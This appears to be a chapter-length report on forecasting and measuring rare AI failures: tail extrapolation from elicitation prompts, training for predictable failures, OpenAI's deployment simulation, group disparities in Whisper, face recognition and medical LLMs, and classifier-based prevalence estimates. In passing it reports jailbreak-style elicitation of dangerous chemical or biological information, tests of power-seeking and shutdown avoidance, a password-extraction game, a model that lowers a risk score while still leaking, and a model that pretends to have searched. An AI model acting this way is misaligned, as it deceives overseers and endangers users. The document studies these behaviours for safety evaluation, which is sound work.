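Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to obtain it. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The researchers drew small test sets at random and used them to forecast the worst-query risk among tens of thousands of the remaining prompts.

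Of the forecasts from a test of 900 prompts to a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. This figure is probably based on about 76 forecasts, because 100,000 prompts per request allow only one such forecast per request and model. Across all the worst-query settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

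The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test, so its forecast depends mostly on ordinary prompts. The line uses only the ten highest scores.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
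| Behaviour frequency: average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk: average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on every measure, and its errors tended to be overestimates, which are safer. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses would make no practical difference, because the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The average error also fell with larger tests, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

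For most of these results, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, rather than of any harmful answer. This saves computation because a model can compute that probability in a single pass. In the dosing example, it would be like counting "Give 50 ml" but not "The right dose is 50 ml". In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were then off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When the worst prompt in deployment had a probability above 50% and no test prompt did, the method forecast this in 75% of cases. But sampling on that scale cannot measure a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that fail very rarely.

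Another experiment used harmless-looking inputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of operator instructions. The average error in the forecast probability of the worst answer was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. The gap was smaller when no instructions in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the average error was 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline.

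Angell and colleagues object to the fixed sentence and propose using their importance-sampling estimates instead. They used 30% of their 7,725 Grok-3 rewordings as a test set and the remaining 70% as a deployment set, then predicted how likely the worst of the deployment set was to exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but the task was easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split puts some version of nearly every request in both. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their own estimates could also be used in the forecasts.

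### When the line is wrong

Random splitting also protected Jones and colleagues from the most serious problem, since their test prompts always came from the same source as their deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the method. The tail must stay straight all the way out to the deployment size, and the test set must include the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. They show that the error in the forecast of the highest score has the form

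forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kind of input,

plus a remainder that is small for some tails and large for others.

The noise comes from drawing a finite sample, and apart from its scale it has the same distribution for every model. The forecast also tends to be too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 random draws is closer to a 1-in-1,800 event. The method misplaces the lower scores less, so the fitted line climbs too fast. When the deployment is ten times the size of the test, the forecast on average matches the worst score expected from a deployment 2.2 times larger still. In the dosing example, that would raise the forecast for 10,000 wordings from 0.56% to about 0.9%. Other ways of assigning rarities to the top scores remove this bias but leave the random variation.

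Curvature is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved tail, and it depends on the model. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

If a test leaves out a kind of question that causes severe failures, the forecast will be too low. Suppose that one parent in 50,000 asks about the dose of an unusually strong imported medicine, and that the chatbot often gets it wrong. A test of 1,000 questions has a 2% chance of including this question, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores could still fall along a straight line, but that line would describe only the other questions. A better forecasting formula would not help if scores on ordinary questions carry no information about the score on this one.

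To see whether this happens with real users, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their risk score used the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast from a 44-prompt test was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where the forecast was furthest below the true probability, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. This ratio showed no consistent trend as models got bigger.

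That is a serious warning about small tests, but 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. Picking each model's worst deployment size also makes the errors look larger. Schwarzer and Niekum ran larger tests on one of the models, Qwen3-0.6B, with a similar score and a broader set of flagged prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Most of the other scores they tried, such as the length of the reply, gave forecasts that were too high on average. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer cannot correct the method by always adding the same margin.

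### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting formula. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large mock deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the mock deployment, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error. A filter blocks any part of an adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

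They tried this in a password game, in which a small language model holds a password and users try to extract it. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell about 60-fold, so the typical error shrank nearly 8-fold. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the leak probability, reduced the squared error less than 6-fold.

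The other main experiment used a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the boards were full of traps. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecast 14-fold, but training the agent simply to score well reduced it 15-fold. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold.

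A model with easily forecast failures can still be unsafe, such as a chatbot that always gives the wrong dose. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the filter and kept the same split throughout training, the squared forecast error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the filter, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary safety training reduced it by about as much, so this is not evidence that predictability itself made the model safer.

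In the first attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts, forecasts improved in all 12 runs, but the models collapsed. In the three that the researchers checked, none of the replies to 16 ordinary prompts was usable, and most consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method, and they went on to develop a gentler version that holds each score near its original value. This version reduced the squared error 3.2-fold on WildChat and 4.4-fold in a harder password game, and the models still answered normally. These smaller figures are a better guide to what a developer could expect without altering the model much.

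Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without removing the danger. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. The rule of three therefore puts the trained version's leak rate on such prompts below about 1 in 2,700.

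The remedy must be trained on a large set of scored inputs, including examples of the rare kinds that the later small test will miss. It is therefore useful to a developer who must make many forecasts for similar tasks, but much less useful when the worry is a kind of question that nobody has collected.

### Forecasts in release decisions

No one seems to have published a test of the line on a frontier model from 2026. Jones and colleagues used models from 2024, and Schwarzer and Niekum leave frontier-scale tests to future work. The published evidence also covers extrapolation by less than a factor of 1,000, while going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion messages would take a factor of a million.

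OpenAI has tested a simpler kind of forecast on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, delete the old model's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. Their forecast for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour is the share of new replies in which an automated grader finds it. After release, they run the same grader on live conversations to check the forecast. OpenAI's post of the same title reports that the company has started using the method in its pre-release safety review, alongside targeted tests and deliberate attacks.

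The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 out of 13 cases, compared with 7 out of 13 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. It did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live software.

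These are forecasts of fairly common failures. The live rates for GPT-5.4 ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and the method counts failures without extrapolating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They mention importance sampling and the method of Jones and colleagues as possible remedies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* criticises the simulation on the same grounds and proposes a way to estimate rare behaviour without access to a model's internals. Its estimates apply to a distribution of prompts that the tester specifies, so they describe real use only as well as that distribution does.

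Combining the two approaches looks promising. Replayed conversations are much closer to real use than prompts written by another model, and a developer could estimate an elicitation probability for each one and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. However, last month's conversations may not represent next month's. In OpenAI's study, changes in what users asked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would have accounted for errors of at most about 2.5-fold, but that result concerns common failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of input can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their rarest, riskiest inputs.

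## How failures concentrate on particular groups

The questions a small test leaves out often come from particular groups. In the dosing example, the parents who ask about an unusual imported medicine may mostly be recent immigrants, and some of them will write in a language the chatbot handles badly. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 across all users could mean 1 in 20 for these parents and almost zero for everyone else.

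### The overall rate as a weighted average

If every use belongs to exactly one group, and group i has a share wᵢ of all uses and a failure rate rᵢ, then

overall failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Suppose 2% of parents write in a language that was scarce in the chatbot's training data, and the chatbot gives them a wrong dose 5% of the time. It gives all other parents a wrong dose 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is

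0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.1% + 0.098% = 0.198%.

The two terms are almost equal, so 2% of the parents receive about half of the wrong doses. The worst-group failure rate, which is the highest rate among the defined groups, is 5%, or about 25 times the overall rate. An update can move the overall and worst-group rates in opposite directions. If a new version halves the failure rate for the majority but raises it to 6% for the minority, the overall rate falls to 0.169% and the developer reports an improvement.

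A random test of 1,000 questions contains about 20 from the minority, and the chance that none of the 20 fails is 0.95^20, or 36%. Even if all 20 succeed, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at the 95% level. A tester who knows which group to look at can sample it directly. A set of 59 questions from the minority has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, whereas a random sample would need about 3,000 questions to include 59 from the minority. The tester can measure each group's failure rate separately, then use the formula with each group's true share of users to get the overall rate.

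### Why failure rates differ between groups

Scarce training data is the simplest cause. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a group that supplies 2% of the examples has about 2% of the weight in that average. More examples from the group would help.

A group's inputs may also take a form missing from the training data. A speech recogniser trained on fluent speakers may do badly with someone who pauses for several seconds between words. Adding recordings of people of the same age and accent will not help unless some of them pause too.

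Labels can carry past bias into the model. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that selected American patients for extra care. The software used predicted medical costs as a measure of how ill each patient was. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. More data of the same kind would have reinforced the pattern, and comparing the predictions with actual costs would have revealed little wrong.

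A threshold that developers set for the majority can produce more errors in other groups. Face-recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people in the majority follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average. About 1 in 1,000 of these pairs then produces a false match. If the scores for such pairs in another group average half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold produces about 5 false matches in 1,000.

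Finally, the same error can harm some people more severely than others, so a comparison of failure rates can miss differences in risk between groups. A tenfold overdose is more dangerous to a child with a damaged liver than to one with a healthy liver, and a reply that most chatbot users would ignore can endanger someone in a mental health crisis.

### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) audited Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, for sentences that nobody had said. It used AphasiaBank interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers cut the speech of 437 people into 13,140 segments averaging 10 seconds and ran each through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they checked by hand the transcripts that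 differed between runs and contained more words than the speaker had said.

"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" (2024) confirmed that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. It classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful because the invented text involved violence, false claims about people or false authority, such as a link to a website. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller. The rest of the text in these transcripts was often highly accurate.

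That gap is modest, and the audit did not measure it precisely. If the segments were independent, the data would fit any ratio between the two rates from about 1.1 to 1.9, but each person supplied many segments, so the range should be wider. The gap persisted (1.8% against 1.1%) when the researchers matched the groups on age, gender, race, education and other characteristics. The true rates were probably higher in both groups, because the method missed any invented sentence that came out the same in both runs.

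Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses were part of the cause, because they leave Whisper with only background noise to transcribe. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In their regression, going from 15% to 41% raised the odds of invented text by about 28%, which explains only part of the gap between the groups.

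Of the 187 segments that had caused Whisper to invent text, only 12 did so again when rerun in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model. Some improvement was to be expected, because cases selected for failing usually fail less often when repeated. But these segments had failed in 312 of 374 runs in the spring, so without any change to the model, roughly four in five should have failed again.

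A follow-up by the same team, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared six commercial services on longer segments from the same archive. It found invented sentences only in Whisper's transcripts, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from speakers with aphasia.

| Test of Whisper | Speakers with aphasia: segments with invented text | Control group: segments with invented text |
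|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, spring 2023 | 92 of 5,335 (1.7%) | 95 of 7,805 (1.2%) |
| Mei and colleagues, October 2023 | at least 53 of 4,342 (1.2%) | at least 3 of 1,843 (0.2%) |
| Koenecke and colleagues, December 2023, rerun of the segments that had failed in spring | 9 of 92 (10%) | 3 of 95 (3%) |

The second row suggests a roughly sevenfold gap, but it is based on three control cases, and the researchers checked only some of the transcripts by hand. Mei and colleagues published in 2026, but their transcripts predate the late-2023 update, so they are not evidence of how Whisper performs today.

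Later work confirmed that Whisper produces text when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) tested it on recordings that contained no speech. The large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The output was often a stock phrase common in subtitles, which is less worrying than an invented diagnosis.

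Engineers have since found partial fixes. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) presents a modified version of Whisper that produces over 80% less text on such audio without losing accuracy on speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), another modified version, invented nothing harmful on the AphasiaBank recordings from the first audit, though it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. But these fixes help only people whose software includes them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) says Whisper is still widely used and warns that its defects may spread to models trained on its transcripts.

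The people most exposed to these errors may also find them hardest to correct. Mei and colleagues point out that aphasia often impairs writing and typing, so a patient may have no easy alternative to speech recognition. They cite an Associated Press report that doctors had used Nabla, a note-taking tool built on Whisper, for more than 7 million visits. Multiplying 7 million by 1% would not give the number of false medical notes, because the audio, the software version and the amount of checking all differ. But a patient who struggles to speak is likely to have difficulty noticing and disputing a false sentence in a medical record.

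### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to search a photo database for the faces most similar to a suspect's. In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported that 15 people were known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false match. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represents some of them in court. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the 2024 arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio by police in Florence, Kentucky, over a fraudulent cheque. Kentucky is not among the ten states on the ACLU's list, so the total is at least 16. Other counts are lower, probably because they use different criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of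 March 2026.

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, had one of the longest detentions. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, recounts how a bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and sent back Williams's name. Detectives in Maryland compared the photos by eye and obtained warrants without checking whether Williams, who had never been to the state, could have been there.

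Face recognition software is designed to return lookalikes, and this weakens the checks that should catch its mistakes. If the culprit is not in the database, the software returns the innocent people who look most like the culprit. Police may then put one of them in a photo line-up with people who look less like the culprit, and the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. The witness's choice appears to confirm the match independently, but the same resemblance misled both the software and the witness.

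According to Yu and Wessler, most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match are Black, and several studies have found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old. These arrests don't show how much of the disparity comes from the software, because the number of searches for each group is unknown. Police may also search for Black suspects more often, or have more photos of Black people in their databases, and either would expose more Black people to false matches. Even the total number of wrongful arrests is uncertain, because people who never learn that software picked them out cannot report that it was wrong. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database, a public register, Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests, and fewer than 7% of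 the defendants were told about the technology.

Yu and Wessler note that some of the people arrested, including Kimberlee Williams, are white. Better software may not prevent these arrests, because police can still give it poor pictures and ignore evidence against a match. The picture used to identify Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom the ACLU represents, came from grainy surveillance footage. Police arrested him although he lived more than 300 miles away and a search of licence-plate records had found no trace of his car near the scene.

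Rules that require police to corroborate a match address the human part of the failure. Under a settlement, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. In Osorio's case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, and allowed the lawsuit against the detective to continue. Corroboration would protect people in every group, including groups whose false-match rate nobody has measured.

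### Medical recommendations for different patients

Comparing error rates between real groups of patients is difficult because the groups may have different illnesses. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, avoided this problem by changing only the patient's social details. They took 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic, and wrote 32 versions of each. One version gave no social details, and the others assigned the patient to one of 31 groups, defined by characteristics such as race, income, housing or sexuality. They gave these versions to nine language models and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

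The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. When patients had high incomes, the models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often.

Because the clinical details stayed the same, the labels must have caused the differences. It is less clear how much harm these differences would cause. No patient received this care, a doctor might have overruled the advice, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment is usually less harmful than a missed heart attack. The models are also more than a year and a half old. The study is good evidence that a patient's group can change a model's recommendation, but it does not measure how often severe failures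 occur in any group.

### Training for the worst group

A developer who knows which groups are at risk can train the model to protect them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) proposes minimising the highest of the groups' average losses instead. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation, gives each group a weight. At each step it increases the weights of the groups with high losses, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total of the losses.

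In one experiment, models were trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of about 97%, but only 60% in the worst group. A new training method raised accuracy in the worst group to about 85%, while the average stayed near 97%.

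The new objective helped only when Sagawa and colleagues also used strong regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, or stopped training early. Otherwise, a large neural network can memorise its training examples and reduce the loss almost to zero in every group, which leaves the new objective almost nothing to improve. In an experiment on recognising hair colour in photos of celebrities, before they took either step, accuracy in the worst group was about 41% with either objective.

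Protecting the worst group can also increase the total number of failures. Suppose the developer of the dosing chatbot can choose between two versions.

| | Failure rate, minority (2% of parents) | Failure rate, everyone else | Overall failure rate | Wrong doses per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5% | 0.1% | 0.198% | 1,980 |
| Version B | 1% | 0.2% | 0.216% | 2,160 |

Version B prevents 800 wrong doses in the minority but causes 980 more among everyone else, so someone who counts every overdose equally will choose A. Those who think it unacceptable to expose any family to a 1 in 20 risk will choose B. The developer may be able to avoid the choice by showing the minority a fixed dosing table in their own language instead of a generated answer.

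All of this requires the developer to name the groups in advance and know which group each training example belongs to. Companies often do not record race, disability or first language, sometimes because the law or their users' wishes prevent it. Developers also had no reason to label pictures of waterbirds on land until they noticed that models made errors on them.

Combining characteristics quickly produces more groups than a test can measure. Two sexes, five age bands, six languages and four levels of education make 240 combinations, so a test of 10,000 people would average about 42 in each, with far fewer in the rare ones. But combinations can matter. Mei and colleagues found that the gap in transcription accuracy between men and women was wider for people with more severe aphasia. Their sample included only 12 people with global aphasia, the most severe type, too few to divide further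 with any confidence.

### Finding groups that nobody has named

Testers can find an unnamed group by looking for what the failures have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this. The tester collects cases with known correct answers and runs the model on them. A second model converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. A clustering algorithm then groups the cases by their embeddings, their correct answers and the tested model's predictions, so that cases in a cluster resemble one another and tend to fail in the same way. Finally, the method gives each group a provisional name by finding a phrase whose embedding is close to the cluster's.

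Eyuboglu and colleagues tried the method in 1,235 settings in which they already knew which group was failing. It identified the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It still missed most failing groups, so a search that finds no failing group is only weak evidence that there is none.

Rare failures make the search harder because a clustering algorithm needs enough failures to group. The random test of 1,000 dosing questions would produce only about two, so the tester would have to collect more from complaints, live monitoring or the rare-event sampling methods described earlier. Any group the algorithm finds also needs a fresh test, since it was selected for its high failure rate and some of those failures may be due to chance. If the clusters suggest that the system fails more often in one language, the tester can write new questions in that language and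 measure the rate again.

### Gaps that come from chance or from the metric

Critics of group comparisons object that some reported gaps are not real. A single failure among 20 people gives an estimated rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Comparing many groups makes false gaps more likely. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time in every one of 50 groups, and a tester tries 100 cases from each. There is a 60% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 4% or more. A tester who reports only the worst group would then suggest a fourfold gap between groups that all have the same underlying failure rate.

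The choice of metric can also create or hide a gap between groups. A system that is right 99.9% of the time for one group and 99.8% for another looks almost equally accurate for both, but it fails the second group twice as often. Similarly, suppose a screening tool detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in each of two groups. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second have cancer, then 67% of flagged people in the first group are ill, but only 15% in the second. The tool has the same recall for both groups but much lower precision for the second.

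Mei and colleagues found a similar problem in speech recognition. Auditors usually tidy transcripts before counting errors, for instance by removing "um" and repeated words. On speakers with aphasia, Whisper made fewer errors than Amazon's service after light tidying but more after extensive tidying, so a company could choose whichever method favoured its product. All six people with aphasia whom the researchers asked preferred the most extensive tidying, because it came closest to what they had meant to say.

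These are good reasons to distrust a single comparison, but some gaps persist under further checks. Mei and colleagues found that all six services made more errors on speakers with aphasia than on the control group. The gap remained in a matched sample and on each of the other metrics they tried. A tester can avoid choosing a convenient metric by deciding beforehand which error does the harm, such as a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy, and can guard against chance by repeating the measurement on new cases from the suspected group.

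## Measuring rare harm in live use

After release, a developer has records of real conversations and no longer has to guess who will use the system or what they will ask. But it is hard to find a few harmful conversations among millions of ordinary ones, most of which nobody will read.

### From a written definition to an estimate

A company starts with a taxonomy, a written guide to what counts as a case. An automated classifier applies the taxonomy to conversations and flags the likely cases. People then read some of the conversations to see how often the classifier is wrong. The company uses those error rates to turn the number of flags into an estimate of prevalence, the share of conversations or users that involve a real case.

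How a harm is defined can affect its measured rate as much as the classifier does. Anthropic's detector for suicide and self-harm on its chatbot Claude also flags users who want to help someone else in distress and some conversations about fiction. That suits a tool meant to direct people to support, but counting every flag as a person in crisis would give too high a number.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, look for eight behaviours of the AI that could lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company. They argue that classifiers should not try to detect the harm itself. Emotional dependence, for example, may develop over many conversations and depends on the person, so it does not show in a single reply. In their best detector, a classifier that needs little compute picks out possible cases,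 and a language model judges only those. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifier cut calls to the language model by 97%.

### Precision and recall

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous conversations.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
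| Flagged | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1,099 conversations per million when only 100 are dangerous, so the raw flagged rate is eleven times the true rate. Only 99 of the flags are correct, a precision of 9%. Accuracy is a useless measure here. The classifier labels 99.9% of all conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anything would label 99.99% correctly.

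The same classifier would have 99.9% precision on a test set in which half the conversations were dangerous. The two-stage detector of Akpinar and colleagues had 86% precision and 76% recall on replies labelled by a person, but they chose those replies to include plenty of the eight behaviours. Its precision in ordinary traffic could be far lower.

A stricter threshold would remove false flags but also miss more real cases. At 9% precision, reviewers read eleven conversations for every dangerous one they find, and there may be few reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

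### Correcting the count

To correct the count, the company removes the false flags and adds the cases that the classifier missed:

real cases = flags × precision ÷ recall.

In the example, 1,099 × 0.09 ÷ 0.99 gives 100. The company can estimate precision by having people read a random sample of the flags. A sample of 400 would contain about 36 real cases. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 7% to 12% for precision and about 73 to 136 for the corrected count.

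The correction described earlier for automated judges would be far less reliable here. If a company put the false-positive rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate 201 dangerous conversations, but if it put the rate at 0.11%, it would estimate none.

The company also has to keep measuring precision, because the number of flags can change little even when the number of real cases changes a lot. If dangerous conversations doubled from 100 to 200 per million, the classifier would flag 1,198 conversations per million instead of 1,099, an increase of only 9%. Precision would rise to about 17%, so someone who still used last month's precision of 9% to estimate the number of real cases would miss most of the increase.

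### Finding what the classifier missed

Recall is harder to measure than precision because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged conversations. The example has one missed case among 998,901 unflagged conversations. If reviewers read 5,000 of these at random and found no harm, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 600 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 14%.

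Some researchers have checked unflagged material, with mixed results. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) mainly checked flagged messages, which gave a good estimate of the detectors' precision but none of their recall. A person who read 29 unflagged messages found 4 missed cases (14%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 31%), so the detectors may have missed many others.

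*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a larger sample of 4,800 discussions between software developers that a language model had labelled non-toxic. Reviewers read them and found 4 that were toxic, or 0.083%. This figure is the share of unflagged discussions that were toxic. The authors call it a false-negative rate, but calculating that rate, or recall, also requires the number of toxic discussions the model caught. At 0.083%, the model would miss 83 toxic discussions in every 100,000 it left unflagged. Its recall would be 92% if it had caught 1,000 others, but 11% if it had caught 10.

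*Beyond Simulations* (2026) covers 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI. The study used a language model as a second detector and sent psychologists the conversations that the model flagged but the safety classifier did not. Because both detectors could miss the same case, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any flags. From this sample, the paper rightly reports only an upper bound on the share of conversations in which a user mentioned suicide or self-harm and the safeguards failed. The bound is 3/600, or 0.5%, so even this careful clinical review could not rule out as many as 100 such failures in the 20,000 conversations.

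Reviewers could estimate the number of missed cases more precisely with the same effort by reading high-scoring unflagged conversations more often and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. This helps only if missed cases tend to score higher than ordinary conversations, but a suicidal message in a language the classifier handles badly may score close to zero.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

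OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimates from a live chatbot. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one category.

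Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. Of that total, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The share of messages was lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts, although the second figure also includes implicit signs. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raises the weekly user count to more than 900 million but gives no new prevalence estimates.

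These rates measure distress among users, not harmful answers. Someone who mentions a suicide plan is counted whether ChatGPT's reply is excellent or terrible. To estimate the number of harmful answers, a reader would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly in these conversations. OpenAI estimates that its October update made replies that fall short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm 65% less common, but does not give the rate before or after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million users each received one reply a week, there would be 42,000 bad replies a week at the 3.5% rate and 4,200 at the 0.35% rate. A reply that falls short of the guidelines also does not necessarily hurt anyone.

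OpenAI does not publish the precision or recall of its classifiers either. In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the 0.07% were the share of users flagged, before any correction for errors, a false-positive rate of 0.035% would mean that half of those users were flagged wrongly. OpenAI calls its figures an initial analysis and warns that small differences in method can change such figures significantly.

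The human labels are uncertain too. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to users in serious distress, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two clinicians who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, or 68% if each approved 80% at random, so the ratings show moderate agreement at best. The clinicians judged the quality of replies, not whether a user was in distress, so their disagreement can't be used as an error margin for the 0.07% or the 0.15%. But any rate of bad replies will depend noticeably on which clinicians labelled them.

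### Scores on deliberately hard tests

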